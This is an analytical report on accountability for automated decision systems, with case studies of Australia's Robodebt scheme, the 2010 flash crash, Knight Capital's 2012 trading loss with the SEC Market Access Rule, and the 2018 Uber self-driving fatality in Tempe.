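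The errors do not cancel out. The software understates her earnings by A$1,000 a fortnight while she is working, but she gets no credit for this because she isn't claiming then. Averaging would have worked if recipients had earned the same amount every fortnight, or if employers had given the exact dates of each job. But many recipients had irregular earnings, and employers did not have to give anything more precise than the tax year.

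Averaging was also wrong in law. The Social Security Act 1991 ties benefits to what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so that people get support when they need it. An average can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so it could not prove a debt on its own.

### The burden of disproof

Averaging would have done much less harm if the department had used it only to choose which files to check, but it treated the average as proof unless the recipient disproved it. The first letter told recipients to explain the difference online. Anyone who did not reply could get an averaged debt. So could people who replied truthfully, because the website showed them the employer's figure for the period and asked them to confirm it. The woman in the example would have confirmed that she earned A$26,000 that year, and the software would then have created her debt. The department did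 not warn people that it would use their answers this way.

The department had good reason to expect that most people would not reply, because only about 40% of recipients had made contact in the 2015 trials. It wrote to the addresses it had on file, which for former recipients were often out of date, and some people first heard of their debts from debt collectors. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Recipients could need evidence from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had gone out of business.

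In 2017 a lawyer at Social Services defended averaging "as a last resort" for recipients who had been given a chance to provide information but had not done so. When recipients did not respond, Human Services could legally require employers to supply pay records, as it had done for years, although this was slower and more expensive. Under Robodebt the department passed the job of checking the figures to the recipients, who had fewer records and no power to demand more.

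A similar presumption helped to convict more than 900 people in Britain. From 1999 the Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, accused people who ran its local branches of theft, fraud or false accounting when Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, showed that money was missing. Until Parliament repealed the rule in 1999, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Courts then went back to presuming that a computer had worked unless someone produced evidence that it had not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions with a single Act. Although the prosecution formally bore the burden of proof, unlike the government in Robodebt, branch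 managers in practice had to disprove a computer's figure without the records they needed, as Robodebt recipients did.

### Who knew, and who could have stopped it

Robodebt involved enough people to raise Thompson's problem of many hands, but several of them knew what was wrong with it before it began. The first objections came from officials at Social Services. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director there, wrote that the proposal was "flawed" because the law assesses employment income by the fortnight, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The department's lawyers also doubted that averaging income was consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 Murray Kimber, a branch manager, said the plan would require a change in the law. At Human Services, a director named Jason Ryman shared a colleague's reservations but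 felt time pressure to push the proposal forward. None of these people had the authority to stop it. They could only warn others, and at first the warning got through.

In February 2015 Human Services sent a briefing to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister. The briefing included Social Services' view that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison signed it, agreeing that the two departments should work on the legal changes. By 3 March officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging. They wrote that no new legislation was needed and that the way of assessing income would not change. A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March as a budget measure. It was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a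 later investigation into six of the people involved.

Officials had left a legal problem out of the document, so most ministers on the committee could hardly have spotted it. But Morrison had signed the briefing a month earlier and could have asked what had happened to the legislation. Holmes criticised him for taking no steps to ensure the departments did the legal work. She also found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew about the averaging and the legal advice while he helped write the proposal.

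By January 2017 it was clear even without legal advice that something was wrong. The news carried many reports of people with demonstrably false debts, and one account described a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, had written to the Minister for Human Services in December to explain why averaging produced wrong figures. Holmes thinks the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Human Services paused the online system to deal with some of its faults, but ministers defended the scheme and attacked the people who complained in the media.

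Government lawyers could advise against averaging but could not stop it. The lawyer who defended averaging in 2017 cited no statute or case, and Holmes found that pressure had influenced the advice. In August 2018 an outside firm, Clayton Utz, told Social Services in a draft that the law did not permit averaging. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, reached the same conclusion in September 2019, nearly five years after the first in-house warning.

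The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had one of the best chances to stop the scheme from outside. Richard Glenn was acting Ombudsman when the office investigated in early 2017. Social Services first sent him only the favourable advice. When his office pressed for anything earlier, senior officials sent the 2014 warning with a false explanation. They claimed Human Services had since changed the plan to let recipients correct their figures, but the plan had always included this.

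Glenn still had doubts. He later told the Royal Commission that he should have referred the department to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). Instead, his office removed the questions about legality from its draft and reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules matched the legislation. Holmes found that the investigation "did more harm than good", The Canberra Times reported, because supporters of the scheme could now use it to deflect criticism. The departments had deceived Glenn, but by the end he had two conflicting pieces of legal advice and an explanation that Holmes thought made no sense.

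The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard recipients' appeals, could decide only the case before it. Some members correctly set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services applied each of these rulings to the person concerned and otherwise ignored it. If the department disagreed with a ruling, it should have referred the case to Social Services to consider an appeal, but that would have risked a ruling with wider effect. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not learn from them.

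Human Services tried the same approach in the Federal Court in 2019, when it recalculated the debt of a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, as zero in the hope of ending her lawsuit. Another recipient, Deanna Amato, sued, and the government settled after the Solicitor-General's advice. This time the court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt.

So the philosophers' responsibility gap doesn't describe Robodebt well. Some people knew that averaging was unlawful, but officials left this out of documents or lied about it, which kept it from others who had the power to stop the practice. Thompson would add that ministers who saw the false debts in the news could not claim ignorance just because nobody had shown them the legal advice.

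### Where accountability broke down

Robodebt reversed the roles in Bovens's three steps of explanation, judgment and consequences. The recipient had to explain herself to the department, which judged her explanation and imposed the debt and the penalty.

To hold the department to account through an appeal, recipients first had to work out how their debts had arisen. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and Holmes found that a recipient could hardly tell from the department's documents what had happened.

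*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc 2020) examines how algorithms weaken each step of accountability when public bodies use them. The overseeing body knows too little about the system to ask the right questions, and the agency can't properly explain or justify a result, so people struggle to diagnose failures and obtain redress. All three problems appear in Robodebt, although its calculation, a division by 26, was not opaque in the way that usually worries people about AI. The cabinet committee, the Ombudsman and the recipients lacked information because officials withheld it, and a more transparent algorithm would not have given it to them.

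The tribunal did reach the second step, judgment, and its members often judged correctly. But when the department lost a case, it had to give up only that debt and could go on collecting all the others. A system that makes the same error in thousands of cases needs a forum that can rule on the error itself. Until the Federal Court cases, the department managed to avoid one. The Ombudsman could examine the whole scheme, but he depended on the departments for information.

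### Who paid

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of a class action brought by recipients. The government then promised to refund every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,960 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, for a further A$112 million. After the Royal Commission revealed how much officials had known, the recipients' lawyers challenged that settlement as too low. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. According to SBS, Commissioner Holmes had recommended against a separate compensation scheme because she thought it would be too complex, and preferred to raise welfare payments generally.

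All this money came from public funds. The recipients were also harmed in ways that a refund doesn't make up for, such as months spent looking for old payslips. Some people who owed nothing paid anyway because they could not prove it.

### Findings against named people

Holmes put her referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter. She sent six names to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body that had opened days earlier. In June 2024 the commission announced that it would not investigate. It thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and said it could not punish anyone or compensate the victims, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. After complaints, the commission's inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a retired High Court judge, reconsidered the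 matter, and the investigation began in April 2025.

In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its finding that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers during work on the 2015 cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four: Morrison; Kathryn Campbell, who had led Human Services; Annette Musolino, its chief lawyer; and Catherine Halbert, a senior official at Social Services.

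Both findings concern lies told to someone whose job was to check the scheme, not the decisions to use averaging and to continue after the false debts became public. Corruption law targets dishonesty, so it may not apply to a minister or manager who asked too few questions, however much harm followed.

The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It had made its findings on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. It had also relied partly on key admissions that were inadmissible in a criminal trial. The commission held its hearings in private because it decided that the case did not meet the legal test of "exceptional circumstances" for public hearings. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* argues that the law allowed the commission to decide otherwise.

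The findings on Morrison remain in dispute. Holmes rejected as untrue his evidence that officials told him averaging was an established practice. The anti-corruption investigators blamed departmental shortcomings for his failure to realise that the departments' advice was misleading, Canberra Daily reported. Morrison took this as vindication in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026). The Greens complain in *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* (2026) that no minister has been held accountable. The complaint is fair if it means a formal penalty, but Morrison had to explain himself in public and Holmes judged his conduct.

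A separate inquiry examined whether public servants had broken their code of conduct. It received 16 referrals, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, an account of how the inquiry worked. In September 2024 the Public Service Commissioner announced that 12 of the 16 had breached the code, and he named two of them, Campbell and Renée Leon, who had both led Human Services. The inquiry covered carelessness as well as dishonesty, but only current employees could face a sanction, and both women had already left the public service.

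### Which rules changed

Parliament amended the Public Service Act in August 2024 to make clear that the commissioner could investigate former heads of agencies. Holmes had also recommended that every new cabinet proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice, and that agency heads be legally required to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has implemented her recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman. These rules should make it harder to repeat what Withnell and Wilson did.

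The government has been slower to change the law on automated decisions. Holmes asked it to consider a single legal framework under which agencies would explain their automated systems in plain language, publish the rules behind them, and give people a clear way to seek review. She also suggested a body to audit these systems. The Attorney-General's Department finished consulting the public in January 2025 but by late 2026 had given no date for draft legislation, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a report by the Vietnamese news agency Tin Tức. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September 2026, and the House of Representatives was still considering it.

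The same report describes a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research body, about a tool the government uses to decide how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates their needs, but the rules forbid the human assessors who meet the applicants from correcting the result.

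## Automated trading: the 2010 crash and Knight Capital

People in charge of an automated trading system may have only minutes to stop it, whereas those in charge of Robodebt had years. Trading firms use programs that decide when to buy and sell, then send the orders to an exchange automatically. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American share market, such a program could place more than 1,000 orders a second by 2010 (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). A person who spent one second on each order would need almost 17 minutes to review one second of the program's orders.

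The programs outperformed their overseers by trading faster than the firms, exchanges and regulators could follow, whether or not they traded better than people.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices had been falling all day on news of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They did not name the seller, later identified as Waddell & Reed.

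According to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), an edited summary of the report, the fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If the market traded 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 4,500 in the next. If other traders then started passing contracts back and forth and the volume doubled, the program would sell 9,000, even though nobody new wanted to buy.

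High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often but never hold much for long, bought the first contracts from the fund's program and soon began to sell them again. As volume rose, the fund's program sold faster. In the roughly 15 seconds before 2:45:28, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. By then the price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and buy orders had dropped to less than 1% of their morning level.

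At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The E-mini's price then stabilised and began to recover, but the disruption had already spread to individual shares. Many firms had set their programs to pause after extreme price moves so that staff could decide whether to continue. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but so many paused that the market lost many of its buyers. Some sell orders were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder bids that dealers enter far below the market price only to meet their duty to quote. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

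That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40. An investor whose $40 share had sold automatically for $15 got it back, but one whose share had sold for $17, a fall of 57.5%, did not. Traders complained to the regulators about the cut-off and the opaque way the exchanges had chosen it.

### Five months to explain 20 minutes

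The two agencies published a preliminary report 12 days after the crash, according to the *Statement by CFTC Chairman Gensler and SEC Chairman Schapiro* (2010). The preliminary report did not really explain the crash, and the full report took almost five months.

Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, described the delay in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010). The E-mini trades on one exchange, so the CFTC had its data within a few weeks. Shares trade on many exchanges, each with its own data formats, and a dedicated SEC team spent three months putting their records into one database. Teams of 20 or more people also interviewed trading firms, holding up to three or four interviews a day. Even then, the staff mostly analysed the trading minute by minute, although many of the firms traded in milliseconds.

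The firms had not understood the crash as it happened either. Many told Berman's colleagues that they had stopped trading because they could not tell whether the prices were real. Berman pointed out that when Procter & Gamble shares were down 23%, buyers in the whole market were not willing to put up $25 million for them, and the shares were down 36% before they recovered. He wondered whether trading had become so fast and complex that only the most sophisticated firms could monitor their own part in it.

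In Bovens's terms, the regulators were a forum that could not yet ask the right questions. Berman wanted a consolidated audit trail, a single record of orders across the exchanges, and said it would have let him give his speech months earlier.

### Who caused the crash

A CFTC commissioner, Bart Chilton, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit", but the joint report gave the fund's sale a central role. The fund had made a similar sale within the previous year, combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, whereas the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

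Thompson would not excuse the fund just because it failed to foresee the details. It knew of a slower method, and it chose to sell $4.1 billion of contracts in a nervous market without setting a minimum price. But it had every reason to want a good price, and it could not see how other firms had set their programs. Waddell & Reed said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. Each program seems to have done roughly what its owner set it to do, and the crash came from how the programs interacted. This is closer to a responsibility gap than anything in Robodebt, although it did not depend on any program being able to learn.

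In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with "spoofing", which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply and demand. He had placed large numbers of sell orders somewhat above the market price, and the government alleged that they had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention.

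Sarao's guilt does not establish how much of the crash he caused. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined E-mini orders to the millisecond in a draft paper, *The Flash Crash*. They found the imbalance of sell orders that the government described, but it was in orders far from the current price. On the days they tested, such distant orders had little or no relation to later price moves. They thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao had caused the crash and found the joint report's explanation consistent with the data.

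They also argued that even if the crash would not have happened without him, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. In that case, he would be a cause of the crash but to blame only for the spoofing.

This evidence counts against the government's account but doesn't refute it. Normal days may be a poor guide to an afternoon when almost all the buyers had left. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some programs could have been monitoring distant orders, and that this could have driven other traders out of the market. The researchers couldn't check because they had no access to the programs.

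Better records would not necessarily have exposed Sarao sooner. CME's chairman told the Senate in 2014 that the exchange kept a record of every order, and Bloomberg reported after the arrest that Sarao appeared to have rebuffed CME's warnings over several years. The CFTC had the full set of E-mini orders within weeks of the crash, but Aldrich and colleagues say the joint report did not accurately show the imbalance that prosecutors later described.

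### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a function it had stopped using nine years earlier. The account in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) comes from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

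Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched Power Peg on after that, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was filled.

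In July 2012 Knight added code for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to process customers' orders with the old code and kept buying and selling after the orders were complete.

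Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small orders in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its eventual loss averaged just over $10 million a minute.

Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen had no automatic alarms, did not display the firm's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

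The loss was so large because the system traded so fast, but Knight's staff had plenty of time to prevent it. The faulty function had been on the servers for seven years, and the e-mails arrived up to an hour and a half before the market opened. In October 2011 the firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Unlike the 2010 crash, this was a failure of ordinary care inside one organisation.

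### The Market Access Rule

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent such losses. The SEC proposed Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in January 2010, before the crash, and adopted it that November. Most of its requirements applied from July 2011 and the rest from the end of November 2011.

The rule builds on the way exchanges admit traders. A fund or a private investor usually reaches an exchange through a broker, whose identifier goes on the order. The broker is legally responsible for everything traded under that identifier. But some brokers had let customers send orders straight to the exchange without any checks, known as "naked access", so a broker could be responsible for trades it did not know about and could not stop.

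The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because they have an unusual price or size or duplicate other orders. The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It can delegate certain other checks, such as whether a customer is barred from trading a share, to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it remains responsible for them. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

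Nobody has to approve individual trades. In the SEC's example, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the program has placed $720 million of orders. If the broker has capped the customer's total orders at $50 million, the program reaches the cap in just over eight seconds and the broker's software rejects the rest. If $50 million turns out to be too much, the regulator can ask the broker why it chose that figure.

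This resembles Thompson's proposal to make particular people responsible for an organisation's design. It also keeps a broker's staff out of the benefits agency official's position, because they can spend weeks choosing a limit that software will apply in a fraction of a second.

The legal standard resembles negligence, since the controls only have to be "reasonably designed". But a broker that trades by mistake generally bears any losses however careful it was, unless an exchange cancels the trades.

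### What happened to Knight under the rule

The SEC found that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving its router with the orders going in. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. In its reviews, Knight had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first under the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, about 2.6% of its loss, and to hire an independent consultant to examine its controls. Knight's trades also moved share prices, so some other traders got worse prices and others got better ones.

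The SEC's order charged only the firm, not the technician or the chief executive, although it found the chief executive's certification defective. In March 2012, he had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certifications in a report that contained a similar error.

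So people signed even the certificate without checking closely enough. The chief executive had far more time than the benefits official and the authority to demand better information, so it is fairer to hold him to his signature. But he still depended on reviews by people who had not looked at the router. The rule is useful because it identifies whom a regulator should question, but the SEC's order did not penalize the Knight officer who had to certify the controls.

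### How well limits have worked

The rule's success is hard to measure because orders that brokers' software blocks don't show up in market prices, and enforcement cases reveal only the failures that regulators found. The cost is easier to estimate. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*, a summary of SEC estimates, gives figures for about 500 brokers that add up to some $46 million a year, or a tenth of what Knight lost in a morning. That is cheap insurance for brokers, but the benefit to society is smaller than the comparison suggests because part of Knight's loss was other traders' gain.

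Supervisors have since tried to make the chief executive's certificate more meaningful. The *Market Access Rule* guidance from FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, bases the certificate on periodic testing of the controls. FINRA also began requiring people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register with it, which places a duty on individuals who work much closer to the code than a chief executive does.

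A recent British case suggests that limits work better when traders can't dismiss them. In May 2024 two regulators fined a Citigroup subsidiary £61.6 million over a mistake in London two years earlier. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares had created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls automatically blocked $255 billion of it, more than half, but the rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had seen a pop-up window with hundreds of warnings but could dismiss it without reading them all, and it stopped none of the order. The case arose under British rules, but it shows the weakness of asking a person to approve a single order, even when the error is enormous.

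The American rule would probably not have prevented the 2010 crash, because it covers securities and the E-mini is a futures contract. Even a similar rule for futures might have allowed the fund's sale, since the fund intended the sale and could afford it. A broker's limits catch errors by one customer or firm, but the crash came from many firms trading within their own limits.

The SEC and the exchanges responded to that problem by introducing circuit breakers, which paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. By October 2010 the breakers had halted trading in about a dozen stocks, according to Berman. He favoured replacing them with price bands that would block extreme trades while letting others continue, but warned that both measures treat the symptom more than the cause.

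### Why trading could use limits

Regulators could assign responsibility in this way partly because the harm is mostly financial. A firm can decide in advance how much it is prepared to lose, and money can compensate anyone who traded at a bad price. Exchanges can also cancel some trades, but this is a limited remedy. They cancelled the most absurd trades of the 2010 crash, but in the Knight case the firm was still left with a loss of $460 million.

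Trading orders must also pass through a broker that the SEC already regulates, so the SEC does not need to find every person who writes a trading program. Cobbe and her colleagues described software supply chains in which there may be no equivalent party.

Software can also detect many bad orders even when the right order is unknown. An order priced far from the market is suspicious whoever sent it, and so are a thousand identical orders. By contrast, a false Robodebt debt of A$2,000 looked like any other debt of that size, and detecting the error required the person's payslips.

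Brokers have a strong reason to set sensible limits because they are often the first to lose money when a program goes wrong. Knight would have paid for a control that cut it off after a minute. The Australian department could have stopped Robodebt almost at once by capping its weekly letters based on its old workload, but it was counting on the money from the extra letters.

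## Driverless cars: from the safety driver to the company

Because a fatal crash cannot be undone, companies that test driverless cars on public roads usually put a person in the driver's seat to take over if the software fails. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down until about a second before the impact.

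### Six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
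| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software starts a plan to slow down gradually |
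| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

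Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard, or the driver time to take over, but the car did not warn the driver that it had begun. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could still prevent a crash after that second, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

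Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre's track test also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on, so the conflict could have been solved earlier.

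While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had reason to know that its safety drivers did not always watch the road. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones, then dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It caught that many even though supervisors rarely watched the videos from inside the cars, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Until autumn 2017, each car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars.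 It had no safety department, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. Arizona had no process for checking a company's safety plans before testing began.

### One defendant

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The board does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, but readers will probably still take the distinction between probable cause and contributing factors as a ranking of fault.

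Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the charging decision to neighbouring Yavapai County. The county attorney there replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so she returned the case to Maricopa County. She recommended an expert study of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

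Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to a Reuters report by Shepardson. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyers said the show had been playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee.

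Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona, Fortune (2019) reported. No manager faced charges.

### How well the moral crumple zone fits

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly protect a technology by taking the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. The failure then looks like the operator's fault rather than a flaw in the technology.

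One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots, two of whom had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. At the worst point the aircraft was so far outside its normal range that the stall warning stopped, and the warning came back on whenever the pilots started to respond correctly. The French investigators listed several causes, including the design of the aircraft's warnings, but American news outlets concentrated on the pilots.

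Elish expects moral crumple zones to form when an accident gets heavy publicity before anyone has investigated it. The Tempe crash fits this well. Within days, television stations were replaying footage of Vasquez looking down, and the police chief said Uber was probably not at fault.

Elish's definition fits Vasquez less well on control. The Air France pilots were trying to save the aircraft while receiving confusing information, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road, a working brake pedal and enough time to react. If the NTSB is right about the phone, she also chose to be distracted. She was seriously at fault, and the definition would be too generous if it cleared her.

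But Uber had given Vasquez a task that people do badly. Safety drivers were supposed to hold their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake while the car drove itself around a loop. She had completed this loop 73 times, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. One of Porter and colleagues' criteria for assigning someone a role is that the task should be achievable with the support available. The support Uber provided was a rule against phones and a camera whose recordings almost nobody watched.

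An incident earlier in the same trip suggests that better support might have helped Vasquez. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to an alert, but in the emergency it came only a fifth of a second before impact.

Vasquez's fault does not reduce Uber's, since Thompson's test applies to each party separately, based on what it did and what it should have foreseen. Uber had already caught 18 distracted drivers, so it should have foreseen another. A safety driver whose mind had simply wandered would be a clearer example of a moral crumple zone, and might well have faced the same headlines. The term describes Vasquez's treatment better than her conduct, since she was the only one of the people whose decisions led to the crash who went to court.

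*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) extends the idea to AI agents. Medsker and Virmani argue that a required human review often works as a liability shield, because the organisation can point to the reviewer when something goes wrong. They add that operators constantly prevent failures, while the system gets the credit for being reliable. A safety driver's unnoticed corrections can likewise make a car look better than it is.

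### Why better machines get worse supervision

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. The operator ends up watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when hardly anything changes. Vasquez had been on public roads for almost 39 minutes.

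Taking over also gets harder, because an operator who rarely controls the process loses the skill to do it, and has to step in when the situation is too unusual for the machine to handle. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training. She also argued, two decades before Matthias did, that a person may be unable to check a machine that makes better decisions.

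The NTSB reviewed later research and similarly concluded that the less often a system fails, the less likely its operator is to notice when it does. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) applies this work to software that makes decisions in government and business. The "control problem" is the tendency of people who supervise a usually reliable system to become complacent, rely on it too much or hesitate to challenge it.

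Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and an alert supervisor catches 95% of them. One mistake gets through every 20,000 miles. Engineers then make the car ten times better, so that it errs once every 10,000 miles, but the supervisor gets bored and catches only half. One mistake still gets through every 20,000 miles, so the improvement has made nobody safer. If they improve the car tenfold again, it errs once every 100,000 miles. A supervisor who now catches only a fifth of the mistakes adds little, since one still gets through every 125,000 miles.

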